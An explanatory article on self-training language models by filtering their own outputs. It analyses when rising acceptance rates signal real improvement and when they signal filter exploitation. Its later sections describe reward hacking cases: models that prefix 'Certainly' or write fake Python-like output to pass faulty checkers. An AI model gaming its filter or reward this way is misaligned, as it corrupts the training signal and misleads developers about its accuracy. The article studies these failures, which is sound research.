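# Rising acceptance rates when a model filters its own training data: improvement or exploitation

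## How a model filters its own outputs for retraining

Language models can learn from text they wrote themselves. Developers sample many outputs from a model, discard those that fail some check, train the model on the rest, and then repeat the process with the new model. This is called self-improvement, self-training or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, among other names. The practice is now common, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standard method for training LLM agents", meaning models that carry out long tasks such as repairing a code base.

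The filter is the rule that decides which outputs enter the next training set, and the acceptance rate is the share of sampled outputs that pass it. The acceptance rate often rises from one round to the next, which sometimes, but not always, means the model has improved.

### The loop in four steps

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran a plain version of the loop with a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

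1. The model writes 8 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. That makes 59,784 solutions.
2. A filter goes through them. In the simplest version a program compares each final number with the answer key and keeps the solutions that match.
3. The model trains on the surviving solutions just as it would on examples written by people, which makes text of that kind more probable.
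4. The new model writes the next batch of solutions, and the cycle starts again. Zhang ran five rounds.

Retraining on unfiltered outputs seems to make a model worse. In a control run, Zhang kept one random solution per problem, right or wrong. Accuracy on test problems rose from 80.5% to 82.1% after one round, then fell to 73.2% by the fifth, while the run with the answer check finished at 85.8%. The two runs are not fully comparable, because the unfiltered run had only about a sixth as much training data in the first round. But *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for coding problems, where training on unfiltered outputs made the model worse and training on filtered ones improved it.

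Fine-tuning a model on the outputs its filter accepts raises the acceptance rate by design, and it does this for any filter, including a bad one. Suppose a model can give only five outputs to a prompt, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the filter accepts the first three. Half of all samples pass. Fine-tuning on those samples moves the model towards its original distribution with the rejected outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one, which gives 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. A model that reached this target would pass every time. The numbers come from Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives the general derivation.

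### Rejection sampling, STaR and self-instruct

Rejection sampling takes its name from statistics. Lambert explains in *Rejection Sampling* that statisticians who cannot draw from a complicated distribution draw from a simpler one and throw out the samples that do not fit. For language models, the simpler distribution is the current model, and the filter is typically a reward model, a second model trained to score answers for quality. If a task has a pass/fail test, the test can replace the reward model.

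In STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The filter checks only the final answer, and the reasoning enters the training set if that answer is right. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that STaR differs from rejection sampling by making one attempt per problem instead of many, and by restarting training from the original model each round instead of continuing with the latest one.

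In self-instruct pipelines, the model writes both the tasks and the answers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used 175 human-written tasks to prompt GPT-3 to generate tens of thousands more. Their filter screens for novelty and format but cannot check whether an answer is correct.

### What the filter consults

Filters also differ in how much they draw on anything outside the model. Roughly from most to least:

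- A reference answer. The filter compares the model's final answer with a known one, as in STaR.
- Program tests. In the standard method that Slinko and colleagues describe, a coding agent's run enters the training set only if its code change passes the tests. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), the filter asks whether a generated software project launches cleanly.
- A proof checker. Software such as Lean, a language for formal mathematics, checks every step of a proof mechanically.
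- A reward model. Its scores rest on human judgements, but on past ones, about other outputs.
- A vote. The filter accepts whatever agrees with the model's most common answer to the same problem, and uses no answer key.
- Self-judgement. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes one model that both writes answers and grades them. It grades each answer several times, and an answer passes if the share of favourable verdicts reaches a threshold.

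Developers also combine these criteria. The filter in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) requires a correct answer and favours questions on which the model's retained attempts agree.

The acceptance rate depends heavily on the filter, even for identical outputs, so a high rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the filter checks. Of the 59,784 solutions in Zhang's first round, the answer check accepted 46,836 (78%) and a majority vote accepted 47,561 (80%). A stricter filter, which also recomputed the arithmetic and checked for contradictions between steps, accepted 30,983 (52%). The majority vote accepted 725 more solutions than had correct answers, so at least 725 of the solutions it accepted had wrong answers. The run with the strictest filter reached the highest test accuracy of the three, 91.0% after five rounds.

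### Two ways to count what passes

Here, "acceptance rate" means the share of sampled outputs that pass the filter, unless the text says otherwise. Published work also reports the share of prompts with at least one passing output, sometimes under the same name. For example, if a model generates 8 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and 3,200 of the 8,000 outputs pass, the rate per sample is 40%. If 700 of the prompts have at least one passing output, the rate per prompt is 70%.

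The acceptance rate per sample and the rate per prompt can move in opposite directions. Suppose that after a round of training 3,600 outputs pass, but only 650 prompts have a pass. The rate per sample has risen from 40% to 45%, while the rate per prompt has dropped from 70% to 65%. The model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it solves 50 fewer problems overall. If 2,800 passes were instead spread over 800 prompts, the rate per sample would fall to 35% and the rate per prompt would rise to 80%.

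If the filter never made a mistake, the rate per sample would be the model's accuracy on a single attempt, and the rate per prompt would estimate pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight sampled outputs is correct. Both rates depend on how hard the prompts are. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that on a very hard prompt the chance of acceptance is close to zero, so a model may need many samples to get one accepted.

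Published figures often give either the share of prompts with an accepted response or the share of all responses that passed, but not both. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses per prompt, and the filter kept only the first that passed, if any did. This produced 1,940 training examples covering 32.33% of the prompts, which implies about 6,000 prompts and 48,000 responses. The share of responses that passed could be anywhere from 4% (if one passed for each covered prompt) to 32% (if all eight did).

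*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a model that answers questions about weather data, reports acceptance rates per sample. For both model sizes tested, an output passed if it earned full credit for the answer and used the right tool. The pass rate was 31.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The pipeline then kept at most two passing outputs per question. A question with eight passes therefore adds no more to the training set than a question with two, so the size of the set is a poor guide to the acceptance rate.

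### Why best-of-N needs a different figure

Some pipelines do not set a bar at all. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers sampled a number of answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained on the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N selection. (The same phrase also describes picking the best answer for a user, with no training afterwards.)

With eight samples per prompt, best-of-N always accepts 12.5% of outputs, however good the model is. Lambert describes a variant that takes the top K outputs from the whole pool instead of one per prompt, but the developer still fixes the share in advance.

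The average score of all sampled outputs is more useful to track than the score of the selected outputs, which depends on how many samples are drawn. Meta's researchers plotted the maximum and median scores for up to 100 samples per prompt, and the maximum kept rising with more samples while the median stayed flat. Comparing averages across rounds also requires using the same reward model throughout. Meta used the best reward model available at each stage, so outputs from different stages would need to be rescored with a single model before their scores could be compared.

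When a model filters samples by a score threshold, the acceptance rate can vary. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), 204,181 of 357,300 samples, or 57.1%, scored at least 0.5 and went into training. The resulting model did not beat its baseline on several benchmarks.

### Good outputs and accepted outputs

The filter can accept bad outputs and reject good ones. If someone with perfect knowledge checked the 8,000 outputs from the earlier example and found 3,000 good and 5,000 bad, true accuracy, the share of all sampled outputs that are good, would be 37.5%. The 3,200 outputs that the filter accepted might then include 2,700 good ones and 500 bad ones.

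| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of good outputs that the filter accepts | 2,700 of 3,000, or 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of bad outputs that the filter accepts | 500 of 5,000, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of accepted outputs that are good | 2,700 of 3,200, or 84% |

Precision measures how much of the data the model will train on is correct. It is easy to confuse with the true-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the filter keeps, but a filter can do well on one and badly on the other. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 64 candidate answers, 16 of them correct. If the filter keeps all 64, it misses no correct answers, but three quarters of the training data is wrong. Keeping only two correct answers gives perfect precision but leaves very little to train on.

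Measuring a filter's precision requires checking the examples it accepted more carefully than the filter did. Wang and colleagues did this for data that had passed their novelty and format filter. One of them read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one example of the task and its answer, and judged 54% of them valid in every part. If those judgments were all correct, the filter's precision was about 54%.

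### The link to reinforcement learning

Much of the recent evidence about filters comes from reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each output a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Zelikman and colleagues show that the filtering loop is close to a special case of this, in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each sample, training multiplies the reward by the change to the model's weights that would make that sample more likely, then averages the results over all samples. Failed samples contribute nothing to the update because their reward is zero, so the model trains only on the samples that passed.

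Xiong and colleagues call rejection sampling "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for this stage of training. They compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that also learns from failed outputs. Their 7-billion-parameter starting model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Rejection sampling raised the average to 52.3%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%.

With a pass/fail reward, the average training reward is the acceptance rate on a different scale. Xiong and colleagues score a pass as 1 and a fail as −1, so an average reward of −0.2 means that 40% of outputs passed. A rising reward curve in a reinforcement-learning paper, like a rising acceptance rate, could therefore reflect either improvement or exploitation.

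The acceptance rate that developers log can differ from the model's actual rate if they calculate it after discarding some prompts. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers trained on 1,568 prompts with 16 outputs each at every step, or about 25,000 outputs. Their sampler drops any prompt on which all 16 outputs pass or all 16 fail, because such a group offers no contrast to learn from. If a model always passes on half of its prompts and passes half the time on the others, its acceptance rate is 75%, but the rate among the prompts the sampler keeps is 50%.

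### The question

Suppose the acceptance rate in the 8,000-output example rises from 40% in the first round to 60% in the fifth, so that 4,800 outputs pass instead of 3,200. The extra 1,600 may come from improvement in the model, exploitation of the filter, or both.

When the acceptance rate rises, the additional accepted outputs may be good solutions that the model could not produce before. They may also be bad outputs that the filter wrongly accepts and that the model has learned to produce more often, which is called filter exploitation. Or the outputs may be no better, and the filter may have become more lenient. This is called judge drift, and it can happen when the model being trained is also the judge. The model may also have memorised prompts that recur every round, or settled on a narrow range of outputs that it could already produce.

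A rising acceptance rate does not by itself show that a model is improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that the score also goes up when a model games it. According to *IQuest-Q1* (2026), outputs that exploit a weak filter can contaminate fine-tuning data and distort the rewards in reinforcement learning. The next round of training then builds on those outputs. Developers therefore need a way to tell when a rising rate is evidence of a better model.

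## What a rising acceptance rate can and cannot show

### From acceptance rate to accuracy

The outputs that pass a filter are a mixture of good ones that it rightly accepts and bad ones that it accepts by mistake. If A is the acceptance rate and p is true accuracy, then

A = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

For the 8,000 outputs in the earlier example, that gives 0.375 × 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.10 = 0.40, the 40% that passed. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a system that samples until the filter accepts an output. Such a system needs 1/A attempts on average, or 2.5 here.

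A developer can read A off the logs but wants to know p. Rearranging the formula gives

p = (A − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health survey, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detects 94.1% of infections and wrongly flags 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected estimate is 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the study that measured the test's error rates included just 32 uninfected people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to accuracy figures from a model acting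 as judge.

If a filter has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20 and accepts half of all outputs, accuracy is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40. If the acceptance rate climbs to 0.80 over several rounds while the TPR and FPR stay the same, accuracy doubles to 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. But if the FPR has risen to 0.70 by then, accuracy is still (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.40. With the TPR fixed at 0.95, an acceptance rate of 0.80 is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 0.84, depending on the FPR.

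By the same arithmetic, if the acceptance rate for the 8,000 outputs rises from 40% to 60% and the error rates are stable, accuracy has risen from 37.5% to 62.5%. If accuracy has not changed and the TPR is still 90%, the FPR must have risen from 10% to 42%, and all 1,600 extra accepted outputs are bad.

### Why acceptance rises under almost any filter

In the earlier example with five possible outputs, training on the accepted outputs raised the acceptance rate regardless of how good the filter was. A short proof shows that the same holds in general.

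Let a be the chance that a given output passes. It can be 0 or 1, or something in between if the filter has some randomness in it. Outputs with a high a are over-represented among the accepted ones: each kind of output takes up a share proportional to its original probability times its a. If retraining makes the new model reproduce the accepted outputs in those proportions, the expected acceptance rate moves from E[a], the average of a over the old model's outputs, to

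E[a²] / E[a]

The new rate minus the old one is Var(a)/E[a]. A variance is never negative, so the rate never falls, and it stays level only when every output has the same chance of passing. This proof comes from ml-notes' technical blog post *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*. It doesn't depend on the quality of the outputs, so it holds whether the filter accepts correct proofs or outputs that begin with "Certainly".

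Selection by preference works similarly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model makes K images, a user picks a favourite, and the next model trains on the favourites. If r is the score behind the user's choices, the average of eʳ rises each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. In the long run the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs and loses its diversity. The theorem holds for any bounded score, including a biased one, and in the paper's image experiments the loop amplified the scorer's biases.

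Filtering by a threshold can lower a model's average score even when the score measures what the developer wants. In a counterexample from ml-notes, a model chooses equally often between a safe action that always scores 0.1 and a gamble that scores +1 or −1 with equal probability. The filter keeps only samples that score above a threshold higher than 0.1. Only winning gambles pass, so the retrained model always gambles. Its acceptance rate doubles from 25% to 50%, while its average score falls from 0.05 to 0. This can't happen if the score is pass or fail and passing is what the developer wants.

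Real training only approximates the assumption that the new model reproduces the accepted outputs. With unlimited data and a perfect filter, one round would produce a model that always passes, which nobody observes. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses the loop with a limited number of samples. It assumes that the filter accepts exactly the correct answers, so a rising acceptance rate reflects real improvement. A better model gets more of its outputs accepted, and the extra training data helps improve the model in the next round. The paper guarantees steady gains only if the starting model finds the task neither too hard nor too easy, and the guaranteed accuracy levels off below 100%.

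### Acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a model's outputs are of three kinds:

- 50% are correct, and each passes with probability 0.9.
- 48% are ordinary errors, and each passes with probability 0.1.
- 2% are errors of a kind that always passes, perhaps because they happen to suit a gap in the filter.

The filter stays the same throughout. In every round, retraining multiplies the share of each kind by its chance of passing, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

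| Rounds completed | Acceptance rate | Correct | Ordinary errors | Always-accepted errors | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 1 | 83.0% | 86.9% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 36% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 83% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 94.7% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 98% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| 31 | 95.1% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 100% |

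The acceptance rate rises in every round, but accuracy peaks near 95% after the third round and then declines. Accuracy improves in the first few rounds because the filter removes ordinary errors. Once those are gone, the only outputs left are correct ones, which the filter accepts nine times in ten, and errors that it accepts every time. These errors therefore make up a growing share of the outputs, and after 31 rounds they outnumber the correct ones.

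Few developers run 31 rounds, but the number depends on how often correct outputs pass. If the filter accepted them only half the time, the always-accepted errors would overtake them after five rounds. If correct outputs always passed, the ratio of these errors to correct outputs would stay the same, and accuracy would settle at about 96%. So in this model, an error takes over only if it passes more often than a correct answer does.

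A developer who measured the filter before training would have found a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 13.6%. With those rates, acceptance can't exceed 90% even if every output is correct. After the third round it is 90.4%, so correcting for the filter's errors gives an estimated accuracy of 100.5%. Edwards and colleagues point out that such an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. This is a weak warning, though, because accuracy has already peaked by the time it appears.

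### Rad and colleagues' threshold

How bad can a filter be before training on it does harm? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, answer this for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that also learns from failed outputs. They work with J = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. In their model, accuracy on a given prompt changes at the rate

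dp/dt = η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. If J is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero it does not move, and if J is negative it falls to zero. Noise in the filter changes the speed of learning but not the destination, and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and degraded when it was negative.

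The retraining loop has the same threshold. After one round that reproduces the accepted outputs, accuracy equals the filter's precision, p · TPR / A. This is higher than p exactly when TPR is higher than A. Since A is an average of TPR and FPR, this happens exactly when TPR is higher than FPR.

In the example with always-accepted errors, the threshold holds in each round, but a J measured once, before training, does not predict the outcome. J starts at 0.90 − 0.136 = 0.764, well above zero, and accuracy still collapses. This happens because FPR is an average over all the bad outputs the model currently produces, and the mix changes. At the start, ordinary errors make up 96% of the bad outputs and keep the average low. By the third round nearly all of them have gone, the FPR is 98%, J is −0.08, and accuracy starts to fall. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that TPR and FPR may drift, and that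 their equation gives the direction of learning only at a given moment. But their "rate, not fate" conclusion needs J to stay positive, and their model gives every bad output the same chance of passing, so it cannot represent an error that passes more often than the rest.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced this kind of failure on purpose. The researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and put known faults into the checker. When the checker made random mistakes, training was slower but reached a similar accuracy. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that one of these models ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct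 checker. When the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of ordinary arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

The damage did not track the starting error rate. Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training with it was worse, apparently because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. The effect of a trigger phrase depended on how common it was at the start and whether outputs containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Among phrases that went with poor answers, common ones caused collapse and rare ones faded away. Correct answers always passed in those runs, so the rare phrases had no advantage over them, as in the version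 of the example where accuracy settles at 96%.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty filters in reinforcement learning and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They also note that nobody has extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to errors that a model can learn to trigger. Until someone does, a positive J at the start of training is reassuring only about evenly spread errors.

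### When a rise does show improvement

The inference from "acceptance rose" to "the model improved" goes through if four conditions hold.

1. The filter separates good outputs from bad ones, meaning that its TPR is well above its FPR.
2. Its error rates on the model's outputs are the same in the rounds being compared.
3. The prompts and the sampling settings are comparable.
4. The gains carry over to new prompts.

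If the first three hold, true accuracy on the training prompts must have risen, and the increase equals the rise in A divided by TPR − FPR. If the fourth also holds, the conclusion applies beyond those prompts to the model in general.

A rising acceptance rate is weak evidence of improvement when the filter's TPR is only slightly higher than its FPR, because a small change in error rates can look like a large gain in accuracy. Suppose accuracy stays at 40% while the FPR rises by 5 percentage points, which raises acceptance by 3 points. A developer who assumed constant error rates would infer a 4-point gain in accuracy if TPR − FPR is 0.75, but a 30-point gain if it is 0.10.

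Of the four conditions, stable error rates are the hardest to assume, because training changes the outputs the filter judges. Comparing two rounds amounts to comparing two models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading that can be when the same error rates are used for both. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge model scored it 12.7 points lower. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates made Gemma 3 appear 33 points worse. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and the correction magnified the resulting error. Successive rounds of one model are presumably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but correcting later rounds with round-one error rates has the same weakness. A developer who measures the error rates again each round does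 not need to assume they are stable.

The acceptance rate can rise just because a batch contains more easy prompts, so the prompts should be comparable across batches. This is fairly simple to arrange but easy to forget. If a model passes 80% of the time on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones, its acceptance rate is 50% on an even mix and 68% on a batch with 80% easy prompts.

The last condition fails when prompts are repeated and the model has memorised their answers, because the model hasn't become able to do anything new. The first three conditions can still hold, since the outputs are correct, the filter correctly accepts them, and accuracy on those prompts has gone up.

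These conditions are sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. In the example with always-accepted errors, the FPR changed in every round, but accuracy still rose from 50% to nearly 95% in the first three.

### When a rise shows exploitation

A steep rise in the acceptance rate is not enough to show that the model is exploiting the filter, though people who distrust self-training sometimes take it as a sign of this. In filter exploitation, training multiplies the bad outputs that the filter accepts. To infer it, one has to establish that such outputs now make up a larger share of everything the model writes, that the filter has not changed, and that the prompts are no more likely to produce such errors than before. The model need not have any notion of the filter, since selection alone is enough to multiply a mistake that happens to pass.

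If the acceptance rate rises while a held-out check stays flat, something is wrong with the acceptance rate as a measure of progress. People often conclude from this pattern that the model is exploiting the filter, but several other things also produce it.

- **Random filter error.** The filter makes mistakes that do not depend on the prompt or on what the output says, once its correctness is given. The model can't learn to trigger such mistakes, so the FPR stays the same however long training lasts. Random error makes the acceptance rate inaccurate, but it can't by itself make the rate climb.
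- **Judge drift.** The filter has become more lenient, and the model may be producing just what it produced before.
- **Overfitting.** The model gives correct answers to its training prompts but not to new ones. The extra accepted outputs are good, which is the opposite of exploitation.
- **Narrowing.** The model concentrates on outputs it could already produce, so single attempts pass more often while variety falls. It happens under a perfect filter as well: in Rad and colleagues' model, correct approaches to a problem compete with one another, and the one that was most probable at the start drives out the rest.

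A rise in the TPR can also increase acceptance without any gain in accuracy, though it gets less attention. A model can learn to present correct answers in a form that the filter recognises. If accuracy stays at 40% and the FPR at 20%, a rise in the TPR from 60% to 90% lifts acceptance from 36% to 48%. Egashira and colleagues saw an extreme case with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Their Qwen model switched to Chinese, and its arithmetic improved only after the false rejections had dropped.

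A leaky filter, one that accepts some wrong answers, does not imply exploitation either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. Some copies earned rewards from the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and others from roughly a hundred additional tests per problem. Training rewards were 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on held-out problems the two groups finished 0.20 points apart, well within the noise. Of the 2,821 programs that only the original tests accepted, an audit confirmed bugs in 48%, and the rest included correct programs that a faulty additional test had rejected.

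Yet the share of false positives among accepted programs did not grow detectably over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests inflated the score from the beginning by letting these errors through, which is a different and milder problem than the model learning to exploit them. The experiment used small models and short runs, so it can't rule out exploitation at a larger scale. The error rate also varied widely across prompts, with false positives making up 45.9% of accepted programs on problems that a check before training had flagged as leaky and 2.1% on the others.

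Improvement and exploitation can also happen at the same time. In the table, always-accepted errors rise from 2.0% of outputs to 5.2% in the first three rounds, so by definition exploitation is under way from the start. Accuracy nearly doubles over the same period. A developer who stopped there would have a much better model, despite the increase in these errors.

### Does the filter set the ceiling?

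If a filter decides what a model learns from, it seems the model can never get better than the filter can judge. harsimony (2022) argued this in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, using the example of a model that trains on its own best short stories. harsimony wrote that "the quality of the filter determines the upper-bound of performance", because progress stops once the filter can't tell the model's good stories from its excellent ones.

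The writer gwern replied that this view was narrow and that the better question is where new information comes from. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves have almost no filter, and they keep improving with more computing power because the rules of the game can generate as much new information as needed. A majority vote over a model's own answers adds no new information. It can still help, because the model may already have a good method that it uses only some of the time, and training on the majority answer makes it use that method consistently. But gwern called this "a trick that only works once", and after that, more rounds won't help if the model's best is not good enough.

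The opponent is the filter in self-play, harsimony answered. A beginner who plays only against random moves soon wins every game and stops learning, while one who faces only a champion always loses and learns nothing. Self-play works because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. gwern disagreed again, saying that progress depends on what the learner takes from each game. A learner that looks only at who won will stall, but it could instead work out the rules from the random games, practise on its own and become superhuman. It could also study the champion's moves, which would give it about 80 expert examples from every defeat.

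For the pipelines discussed here, harsimony's argument is stronger, because rejection sampling, like a learner that sees only who won, gets nothing from the filter except accept or reject. Once all of a model's outputs have the same chance of passing, the variance of a is zero and selection can't improve the model further, however much better the outputs could be. Still, gwern's question helps explain why a good filter isn't enough. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a solution that the model had no chance of producing at the start never gains any probability, so on some problems the model's ceiling is well below what the filter could recognise.

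A later result supports parts of both positions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for the simple case of linear regression, that an outside filter can make a model improve in a loop that would otherwise degrade it, because the filter adds information. But in the long run, retraining pulls the model towards whatever the filter scores as correct. Unless the filter is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse. This limit is harsher than the one harsimony proposed, because a model that has reached its best under an imperfect filter may get worse if the loop keeps running.

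## Filters that check a known answer: STaR and its successors

An answer key is about as reliable as a filter gets, because checking a final answer against it rarely goes wrong apart from formatting slips and errors in the key. If a good output means one with the right final answer, the TPR is close to 1, the FPR is close to 0, and the acceptance rate nearly equals true accuracy on the training prompts.

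But the filter checks only the final answer, while the model trains on the whole solution. If a good output must reach the right answer by sound reasoning, every lucky guess is a false positive, and the false positive rate may be far from zero.

### STaR step by step

Zelikman and colleagues started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from collections of questions with known answers.

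1. The model sees a few worked examples and then a question. It writes a rationale, meaning a short explanation, followed by an answer. It makes one attempt per question, with little randomness.
2. The filter keeps the rationale if the answer is correct.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale ends in that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed, as if the model had worked it out unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
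4. Training starts again from the original GPT-J, using all the accepted rationales, and the loop runs until performance levels off.

The hints are there because the loop otherwise learns nothing from questions the model fails. Once it stops solving new ones, it stops improving.

On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it saw only the worked examples. STaR raised this to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. GPT-J trained to answer without rationales scored 60.0%. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%. These results date from 2022. By comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model in Zhang's experiments scored 80.5% on GSM8K before any self-training.

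### Accepted in training, correct on new questions

STaR attempts each training question once without a hint, so its acceptance rate is the share it answers correctly on that attempt. The last column below gives accuracy on questions outside the training set.

| Run | Accepted without a hint | Accepted with a hint | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, no hints | 69.7% | – | 68.8% |
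| CommonsenseQA, hints | 78.2% | 8.5% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K, no hints | 25.0% | – | 10.1% |
| GSM8K, hints | 28.2% | 0.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA without hints, the acceptance rate predicted accuracy on new questions well, but on GSM8K it was more than twice the test accuracy.

Memorisation is the most likely reason. Zelikman and colleagues increased the number of training steps by 20% each round, up to a cap of 7,912. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the original code's batch size as 8. At that size, one late round would go through the roughly 1,900 accepted GSM8K solutions more than 30 times, and the new model would then attempt the same questions. The fourth condition, that gains carry over to new prompts, therefore holds for only part of the GSM8K acceptance rate.

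STaR's accuracy on new problems more than tripled, so the gap does not mean that the method failed. The extra accepted outputs have correct answers, so the gap is not a sign of filter exploitation either. A small gap, as on CommonsenseQA, is no evidence that the reasoning is sound, because the test uses the same answer check as the filter, so a lucky guess passes both.

Zelikman and colleagues combine the hinted and unhinted shares when they report training data used, which was 86.7% for CommonsenseQA and 28.7% for GSM8K. Comparing 69.7% without hints to 86.7% with them would therefore break the third condition, that prompts and sampling be comparable. The figure comparable to 69.7% is 78.2%.

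### What the hints let in

When the prompt contains the answer, a matching answer is poor evidence that the reasoning led to it. But GPT-J did not simply copy the hint. On these figures, when given hints, it correctly answered about two in five of the CommonsenseQA questions it had failed, and fewer than one in a hundred of the GSM8K ones.

Hints did help in some of the original experiments. They raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points, and one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

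Later researchers had less success with hints. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, so they didn't use hints. Koh and colleagues switched them off for mathematics because they lowered performance. The model in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) often wrote rationales like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". The researchers had to write a more detailed prompt and add a judge model to keep only rationales that read like independent analysis.

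The trained model can also pick up traces of the hint. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) trained student models on explanations that a teacher model wrote after being given the diagnosis. One student corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.28 for the teacher, apparently because it had learned phrases that referred to the "ground truth". Removing such phrases from the training data reduced the rate to 0.15.

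Giving a model the answer also doesn't seem to improve the reasoning it writes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compared reasoning written with and without the answer and found no general benefit. On GSM8K, providing the answer lowered reasoning quality for all four models tested.

A hint may work better if it includes the model's own failed attempt as well as the correct answer. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the model both and ask for a corrected solution. They remove the final answer from the correction and keep the correction only if the model reaches the same answer from the remaining reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 22.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 17.9%. Without the check, the average was 21.0%. When the model saw the answer but not its failed attempt, the average was 18.0%, so a plain STaR-style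 hint gained almost nothing in this setting.

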